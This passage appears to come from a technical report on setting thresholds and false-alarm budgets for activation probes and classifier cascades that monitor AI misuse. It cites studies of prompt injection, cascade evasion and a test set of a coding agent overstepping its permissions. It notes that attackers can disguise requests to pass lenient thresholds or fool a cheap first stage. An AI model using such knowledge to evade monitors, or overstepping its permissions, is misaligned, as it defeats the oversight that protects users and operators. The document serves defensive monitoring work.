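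The main AgentDojo probe had enough benign cases for a 10% false-alarm budget, and its threshold should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In testing, it raised 14 false alarms among 75 benign cases. The probability of at least that many would have been 0.17% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets used different user tasks, and their benign scores evidently differed too. The operator needs benign examples of the new tasks, since more examples of the old ones would not help.

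The audit can't show how often activation monitors fail, because Gao did not choose the settings at random. The AgentDojo test covered one type of attack on one small model, and its 38 positive cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Ten attempts per case is also a strict unit for counting false alarms. When Gao recalculated the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget using only the first five attempts, it was 10.6%, so the overshoot appeared only with more retries than many systems would make.

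In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Leaving them out lowered detection at the 5% budget only from 72% to 71%. Gao had already seen earlier results from this benchmark and the high-stakes one. Gao also did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor. The audit shows well how to reject a monitor, but it contains no example of one that passes.

### Setting one budget for requests and answers

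Alfano and colleagues had far more data, including 3,846 benign sessions for setting thresholds. They set their budget per session because a single false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. Their probe scores two kinds of chunk, user requests and model assistance. Harmless chunks score in a different range for each kind, so a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

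The calibration starts with two thresholds, one for requests and one for assistance, each of which flags 5% of the benign chunks of that kind. Both thresholds then move by the same amount until at most 5% of benign sessions contain a flagged chunk. Suppose the starting thresholds are logits of 2 for requests and 3 for assistance. If a session's highest request scores 2.5 and its highest assistance chunk scores 3.2, they exceed their thresholds by 0.5 and 0.2, and the session's score is the larger excess, 0.5. If 5% of benign sessions score 1.2 or more, the final thresholds are 3.2 and 4.2, and this session raises no alarm.

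The first step fixes the gap between the two thresholds, which the session budget alone would not determine. Alfano and colleagues did not compare other ways of choosing the gap, so a different gap might catch more harm within the same budget. They also left no safety margin. A 5% limit on 3,846 sessions allows 192 alarms, whereas the umbrella algorithm would have allowed about 170.

On new test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, which is over budget by less than one standard error. At the same thresholds, it flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign sessions and 10.83% of all benign chunks. A developer could call any of these three flag rates the false-alarm rate.

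The highest figure includes harmless chunks from harmful sessions. The probe flagged 21% of these chunks, though some were probably harmful and mislabelled. The other two figures show how alarms add up over a session. The published rates imply about 13 scored chunks per benign session. If every session had 13 independent chunks, a false-alarm rate of 0.80% per chunk would produce alarms in about 10% of sessions. The actual share is about half that, partly because alarms cluster in the same sessions and partly because sessions differ in length.

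### The same thresholds on other traffic

Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and ran the probe on other benign material.

| Benign material | Flagged, 1% setting | Flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| All test sessions | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Synthetic sessions | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment sessions | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Conversations from the data company Handshake | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Agent sessions from Gray Swan | 1.75% | 19.30% |
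| Ordinary coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Single benign security requests (CyberSecEval) | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The Gray Swan figure seems to rest on only 57 benign sessions and has a standard error of almost nine points. At the 5% setting, the Handshake and CyberSecEval figures are also within two standard errors of the overall rate, so chance could explain those differences. The gaps between the synthetic, deployment and coding sessions are too large to be explained by chance. The 5% limit held approximately for the mix of sessions the researchers used to set it. On ordinary coding, the probe raised about a ninth as many alarms as the limit allowed, even though some of those sessions were more than a million tokens long. A company whose customers mostly write software could therefore lower the threshold a good deal and catch more attacks.

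A company whose customers work in security faces the opposite problem. The rate in the last row is per request, and ten such requests in one session would give a 45% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. The session budget is a poor guide to the false alarms these users would see, because they were a small part of the data it was based on.

Other monitors have raised alarms both more and less often than their targets. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold of a classifier built on a small language model to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused only 0.038% of production traffic. In *RESCUE*, one robot monitor had a false-alarm target of 5% on validation data but averaged 26.5% in use. Another had a rate of only 2.3%, but the researchers estimated that acting on its alarms would still have done more harm than good.

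A developer can avoid some of these surprises by first running the monitor on live traffic, scoring exchanges but taking no action. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate of their final system this way. Because nearly all ordinary traffic is benign, the developer can detect an excess of alarms without labelling the exchanges.

### Average budgets and group budgets

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for one group, as Fable 5's biology blocks showed. The gap is smaller for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, but it still matters. That probe's false-alarm rate is 0.7% for ordinary short prompts and 6.7% for benign security requests. If the alarms were independent, someone who makes 20 requests a day would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm each day with ordinary requests and a 75% chance with security requests.

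Two monitors with the same average flag rate can also flag specialists' benign requests at different rates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, yet the probe flagged more benign science requests than separate classifiers did. A developer who looked only at the WildChat figures would have missed this difference.

An operator can instead set a budget for each group. Suppose that ordinary benign requests have a mean score of 0, benign security requests a mean of 1 and attacks a mean of 3, and that each group has a standard deviation of 1. Security work is 2% of benign traffic, and every attack looks like a security request. The operator can tell which requests concern security and give them their own threshold.

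| Rule | Ordinary requests flagged | Security requests flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One threshold, 1% on average | 0.85% | 8.3% | 73% |
| 1% limit for each group | 1% | 1% | 37% |
| 5% limit for security, 1% on average | 0.9% | 5% | 64% |
| Whole 1% average spent on security | 0% | 50% | 98% |

The last rule uses an average budget most efficiently, but it would make the service nearly useless for security staff. Equal limits protect them but halve detection compared with a single threshold, because attacks resemble security work. The 5% limit is a more attractive compromise, since it reduces false alarms for security staff by about 40% and lowers detection by nine percentage points.

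The example assumes that attackers can't move their requests into a different group. If an operator sets a lenient threshold for one kind of request, attackers will try to disguise their requests as that kind. Under the last rule, an attack that passed for an ordinary request would never raise an alarm. The operator should therefore test each group's threshold with attacks disguised as that group's normal work.

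Group budgets need much more data. Each group needs its own 299 benign examples for a 1% limit, and the 95% confidence applies to one group at a time. To be 95% confident that all of ten groups are within their limits, the operator can allow each a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the minimum to 528 examples per group, or 5,280 in total. If a group accounts for one benign exchange in 1,000, an operator sampling at random would have to sort through about 528,000 exchanges to find enough examples for that group.

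Small groups often have too few examples to set a strict limit. AgentDojo's tasks span four simulated workplaces, and Gao had too few cases to set a separate budget for each. At the 5% budget, a text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Those percentages come from two false alarms, so the true Slack rate could be much lower or higher. An operator with so little data can set a looser limit for the group, which needs fewer examples, or merge it with similar groups. Merging is risky if the groups' scores differ, because the average can hide a high false-alarm rate in one of them.

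An operator also needs enough examples of attacks to measure detection for groups with few users. A threshold that meets the false-alarm limit for biologists may catch almost no biological attacks, and the operator would not see this in an overall detection rate. Until the operator has enough data to set separate thresholds, it can at least report both error rates for each field, with their uncertainty.

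### When the model or the traffic changes

Updating a model can make a threshold wrong even if the probe stays the same, because the probe reads activations that the update may have changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse.

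Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and refusal probes the least, even though some of the fine-tuning directly targeted refusals.

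AUROC understates how much detection falls at strict thresholds. For harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by ten percentage points. Individual results are noisy because each probe had at most 150 benign test examples, so the 1% threshold depends on one or two of them. These detection rates assume that the threshold is reset after the update to keep false alarms at 1%. An operator who keeps the old threshold may also get a different false-alarm rate, even if the ranking of exchanges hasn't changed.

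The signal usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction in activation space. Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the new activations. Realigning the activations, which requires no labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Larger models and longer training might cause changes that realignment can't repair. After any repair, the operator should reset the threshold on fresh benign exchanges run through the updated model, then replay recorded attacks to check the detection rate.

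Traffic can change without any update, for example when a university buys access for its biology department. The live alarm rate gives an early warning. With a 0.1% budget, an operator expects about ten false alarms in 10,000 exchanges. If the rate doubles, the operator should see about 20. Had the rate stayed at 0.1%, there would be only a 0.3% chance of seeing that many or more. A large service handles 10,000 exchanges very quickly, but a group that sends 100 a day would need 100 days to collect the same evidence.

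More alarms could also mean more attacks, so someone should read a sample of the alarms before raising the threshold. An automatic rule that keeps the alarm rate constant would be dangerous because it would raise the threshold during a wave of attacks, and attackers could trigger this by flooding the service with suspicious requests. A fall in alarms should be checked too, because a probe that no longer works after an update may raise none.

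Frequent recalibration weakens the statistical guarantee because, as Gao notes, the guarantee covers a single threshold, not a series of them. If an operator sets a new threshold from fresh data every month, and each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, there is a 46% chance that at least one will exceed it in a year. To keep the yearly chance within 5%, the operator can divide the 5% monthly chance by 12. For a 1% budget, that raises the minimum number of benign sessions needed each month from 299 to 546.

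## Dividing the budget between stages and responses

If an operator can only respond to an alarm by blocking, every false alarm has to fit into one tight budget. Most deployed systems can also pass a suspicious exchange to a better classifier before the user notices anything, or respond with something milder than a block. Either option lets the operator tolerate more false alarms from the probe, but the operator then has to set several thresholds instead of one.

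### How errors combine in a cascade

In the simplest cascade, stage one checks all traffic and passes whatever it flags to stage two, which decides whether to block. An exchange has to trigger both stages, so the rates multiply. Suppose stage one flags 10% of benign exchanges and 98% of harmful ones, and stage two confirms 0.5% and 95% of those. Then

false-alarm rate = 10% × 0.5% = 0.05%

detection rate = 98% × 95% = 93.1%

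Of 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, stage one sends about a million to stage two and misses 20 harmful ones. Stage two blocks 931 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 benign ones, and misses 49 harmful ones.

A false alarm at stage one only triggers a second check, which nearly always clears the user, but a miss is final because stage two never checks the exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weaker model to classify a prompt as harmless bypasses the stronger one. The operator should therefore set stage one's threshold low, so that it misses few attacks.

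The stage-one threshold can also be too low, because the more benign exchanges reach stage two, the stricter stage two has to be to keep the whole system within budget. The table shows this for two hypothetical stages with independent errors. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Benign scores average 0 at both stages, while harmful scores average 3 at stage one and 4 at stage two. Every row has a total false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

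| Benign traffic sent to stage two | Detected by stage one | Confirmed by stage two | Detected by the system |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 75% | 99% | 74% |
| 5% | 91% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 30% | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| 100% (no first stage) | – | 76% | 76% |

The best setting sends about 10% of benign traffic to stage two. Sending a tenth as much lowers detection by 14 percentage points, while sending three times as much lowers it by 3 points, so it is safer to send too much than too little.

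The cascade also beats stage two alone, even though stage one is the weaker classifier, because stage one removes many benign exchanges that stage two would have flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in their tests. They caution that the effect may disappear if attackers can reliably avoid triggering stage one.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The benign exchanges that reach stage two are the ones stage one flagged as harmful. If stage two reacts to the same features, it will confirm many of these false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) defines ρ as the share of stage one's mistakes that stage two repeats automatically. If ρ is 5% in the first example, stage two confirms about 5.5% of the false alarms instead of 0.5%, so the system blocks about 55,000 benign exchanges instead of 5,000. If ρ is 100%, stage two clears none of the false alarms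 and only adds delay. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

An operator should therefore measure false alarms on the whole cascade rather than multiply two rates from separate tests. Hiding stage one's verdict from stage two also helps. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, hides the first verdict because a second judge that sees it has more information but makes errors that depend on the first judge's.

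Shared misses matter less in this kind of cascade, since an attack that gets past stage one is already through. Separate misses add up, as they did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent's auto mode uses classifiers to decide whether it may take an action, so that users don't have to approve each one. The arithmetic is the same for these classifiers, although they are not activation probes. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises the results.

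| Test data | Error | Stage one | Whole system |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed about 11% of the correct alarms in the real cases and 4% in the synthetic ones. Most of the misses therefore came from stage two, which was supposed to be more accurate. Because there were only 52 real cases, the system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

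### Anthropic's cascades

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set different targets for the two stages of their first cascade, both of which were language models. They set stage two to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, which is a false-alarm budget. They set stage one to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which is closer to a cap on misses. About 10% of traffic went to stage two, and the system refused 0.036% of production queries.

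If stage one costs c₁ per exchange, stage two costs c₂, and a share *f* of traffic reaches stage two, the average cost is

c₁ + *f* × c₂

Stage one used about a third as much computation as stage two, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of running stage two on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than Anthropic's earlier single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. A more efficient stage-two model accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two.

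The next version used a linear probe as stage one. The probe takes almost no compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to stage two, so the formula gives 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. That matches the eightfold reduction in compute that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the total reduction was about 40-fold. The final flag rate on live traffic was 0.05%, so stage two cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

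The probe-first system did not reduce refusals. Its flag rate was slightly higher than that of the version without a probe, though the measurements come from different periods. The system is also not clearly more secure. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade, and chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that the system saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it changes either error rate.

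In the probe-first system, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the stage-two classifier's. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 0.85, which would still raise an alarm at a threshold of 0. An attacker who fools only the classifier may therefore fail. Combining the logits works best when the probe and classifier make different mistakes, as they tended to in Anthropic's tests.

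### Deferring only the uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe sends every exchange that scores above a single threshold to the next stage, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful. Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini probe two thresholds. Their system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

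The probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone scored 2.04% on the weighted error that was also used to set the probe's threshold. The best cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deferring more prompts to Flash than this cascade did raised the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

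Most of the error bars in these results overlap, mainly because a different set of 100 training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. The researchers also plotted the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make its best point look slightly better than it is. They give the share of deferred prompts as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cost of one fiftieth fits the smaller figure better, unless the deferred prompts were unusually short. The evidence supports the cascade as a cheap substitute for Flash but doesn't establish that it is more accurate.

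McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues also defer uncertain cases when detecting high-stakes conversations. They send the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and average the two predictions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their probes alone caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Combining the two kinds of monitor worked better than using either alone, and even a small language model that performed worse than the probe improved the result.

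Measuring uncertainty by distance from the median score works when about half the conversations are high-stakes. When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is obviously harmless, and this rule would waste stage two on ordinary requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets. An operator of a misuse monitor therefore has to place the band of scores sent to stage two near the top of the range.

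### Choosing among several responses

Adding a milder response than blocking changes the cost rule, but the method stays the same. The operator works out the expected cost of each response for a given probability of harm, *p*, and picks the cheapest. Suppose the system can allow an exchange, reroute it to a weaker model or block it, with these costs in units of one wrongful block:

| Response | Cost if benign | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
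|---|---:|---:|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*p* |
| Reroute | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2(1 − *p*) + 100*p* |
| Block | 1 | 0 | 1 − *p* |

Rerouting has a lower expected loss than allowing when 0.2(1 − *p*) + 100*p* < 1,000*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.2 / 900.2, or about 0.02%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than rerouting when 1 − *p* < 0.2(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, which gives *p* > 0.8 / 100.8, or about 0.8%. If the system can only allow or block, the threshold is about 0.1%, as before. Adding rerouting therefore lowers the threshold for intervening about fivefold and raises the threshold for blocking about eightfold.

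For any two neighbouring responses, the threshold is

*p* > extra cost if benign / (extra cost if benign + harm prevented)

where both quantities compare the stricter response with the milder one. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfectly calibrated probe trained on balanced data would reroute above a score of about 0.69 and block above about 0.99.

A milder response is not always useful. Rerouting has a place between allowing and blocking only if

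(cost of rerouting a benign exchange / cost of blocking it) + (harm after rerouting / harm after allowing) < 1

In the example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the weaker model gave attackers 85% as much help as the stronger one, the sum would be 1.05, and the operator should only allow or block.

The operator can add logging and human review in the same way. Suppose logging a benign exchange carries a loss of 0.001, and logging a harmful one reduces the harm from 1,000 to 900 because staff sometimes trace the attacker later. Prompt human review carries a loss of 0.02 for a benign exchange and reduces the harm from a harmful one to 600.

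| Response | Cheapest when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|
| Allow | below 0.001% |
| Log | 0.001% to 0.006% |
| Log and review | 0.006% to 0.036% |
| Reroute | 0.036% to 0.8% |
| Block | above 0.8% |

Review replaces rerouting as the best response in part of the range, so the rerouting threshold rises. The blocking threshold doesn't change, because rerouting is still the best response just below it. All these costs are invented, and an operator should check how much the thresholds move when the costs change.

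### Chow's rule for deferring

Asking for a second opinion is another choice of this kind. In 1970, Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If either error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, the classifier should decline whenever *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form, in which the classifier should decline when the expected loss from deciding is at least the loss from declining.

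For a misuse monitor with a cost ratio of 1,000, the expected loss from deciding without a second check is the smaller of 1,000*p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of misuse. If a second check adds a loss of 0.01, Chow's rule defers every input with *p* between 0.001% and 99%. The band is this wide because the check adds so little loss and the rule assumes the check is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out this assumption and treats Chow's rule as a special case of a cascade.

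With a fallible second stage, the cost of deferring also includes its errors. If it misses 5% of harmful exchanges, raises false alarms on 0.5% of benign ones and has the final say, deferring costs

0.01 + 50*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*)

The lower limit barely moves, to about 0.0016%, but the upper limit falls from 99% to about 1.9%. Above that, blocking immediately has a lower expected loss than sending the exchange to stage two, which might clear an attack, even though up to 98% of the exchanges blocked at the limit are benign. This is a good argument for an upper threshold like the one in the Gemini cascade. Anthropic's weighted score has a similar effect, since a very high probe score can outweigh a mistaken clearance by the classifier.

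Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which raw probe scores seldom provide. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an equivalent rule that picks two points on the ROC curve by minimising total cost. An operator can find these points by trying pairs of thresholds on labelled data, with the harmful examples weighted to match the base rate.

### How much can reviewers handle?

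The thresholds for human review are based on the assumption that the operator can always add another reviewer for the same price. The imaginary probe from earlier sections has scores that average 0 for benign exchanges and 2 for harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the review band in the table would contain about 17% of its benign traffic, or 1.7 million of 10 million exchanges. If the service handles those 10 million exchanges in a day, ten people reviewing 200 cases each can read only 2,000 of them.

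*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage triage for web attacks, deals with this by setting a benign budget, the share of benign traffic that can be sent to the slower stage. The budget for the ten reviewers is 0.02%, but if the second stage were a language model, it might be 5% or 10%.

When reviewers can't read everything in the band, the operator should give them the cases where review helps most. In the example, those are the cases with about a 0.025% probability of harm, where logging and rerouting would otherwise be equally good choices. The highest-scoring exchanges need less review because the system will block them anyway, although staff may still want to read them before banning an account. If some attacks are much more dangerous than others, severity should also affect the order of review.

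*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that provides such an order. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and report any potential harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate produces far more false alarms than people can review, so the priority score matters as much as the flag. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also missed. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can start a review but can't stop that response.

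Reviewers also become less careful when nearly every case is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, they stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

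These people were approving an agent's commands, and trained reviewers of misuse may do much better. But if trained reviewers did equally badly, a cascade whose first stage caught 98% of attacks would catch only about 13% overall. An operator can measure how well its reviewers do by slipping known attacks into the review queue and counting how many they catch.

### Delay while the answer streams

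A second check takes time, and the model may be showing the user its answer while the check runs. A probe adds almost no delay. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, timed one at 0.23 milliseconds per request on an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 96 milliseconds for a separate safety check. The second check can take much longer if it has to process a long conversation.

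The system can pause the answer during the check or let it continue. Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second and the check takes two seconds. If the answer continues, the user sees another 160 tokens, which may contain the dangerous part. If the answer pauses, and 5.5% of exchanges need one check, a service with 10 million exchanges pauses 550,000 times, and only about 5,000 of those pauses end in a refusal. The operator can compromise by pausing only the exchanges that score above a second, higher probe threshold and checking the other suspicious ones while the answer continues.

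Late alarms also prevent less harm. If an attacker has already received half of the harmful help, rerouting or blocking can prevent only half as much harm, so both thresholds in the three-response example roughly double, to about 0.04% for rerouting and 1.6% for blocking. A monitor that checks a copy of the traffic after the user has received the answer can't prevent any of that answer's harm, so it is suitable only for logging, review and action against accounts.

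### Do milder responses invite more false alarms?

Under the cost rule, operators should accept more false alarms, sometimes far more, when each one does less damage. The table applies the three-response example to 10 million exchanges, with the same imaginary probe and base rate as before.

| | Blocking alone | Rerouting and blocking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign exchanges blocked | 157,000 | 7,000 |
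| Benign exchanges rerouted | 0 | 802,000 |
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 440 | 117 |
| Harmful exchanges rerouted | 0 | 609 |
| Harmful exchanges allowed | 560 | 274 |
| Total cost, in wrongful blocks | 717,000 | 502,000 |

Rerouting lowers the total cost by 30%, but the system now interferes with about 809,000 benign exchanges instead of 157,000. This reduction assumes that rerouting a benign user is a fifth as bad as blocking them. If it is more than about 47% as bad, blocking alone would have been better. The same is true if the weaker model leaves more than about 45% of the harm in place, because the new policy reroutes many attacks that the old one would have blocked.

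Operators may easily underestimate how much a milder response harms users. Someone who gets a slightly worse answer may not notice, or may blame the model, whereas a blocked user knows what happened and can complain. The harm also varies between users, as it did with Fable 5's fallback.

An operator who reports only blocks could announce a fall in wrongful blocks from 157,000 to 7,000 while interfering with five times as many legitimate exchanges. To prevent this, the operator can set a separate false-alarm budget for each response and apply it to specialist groups as well as to all traffic. The operator can also estimate how much rerouting worsens the answers by having both models answer a sample of the benign requests that the probe flags.
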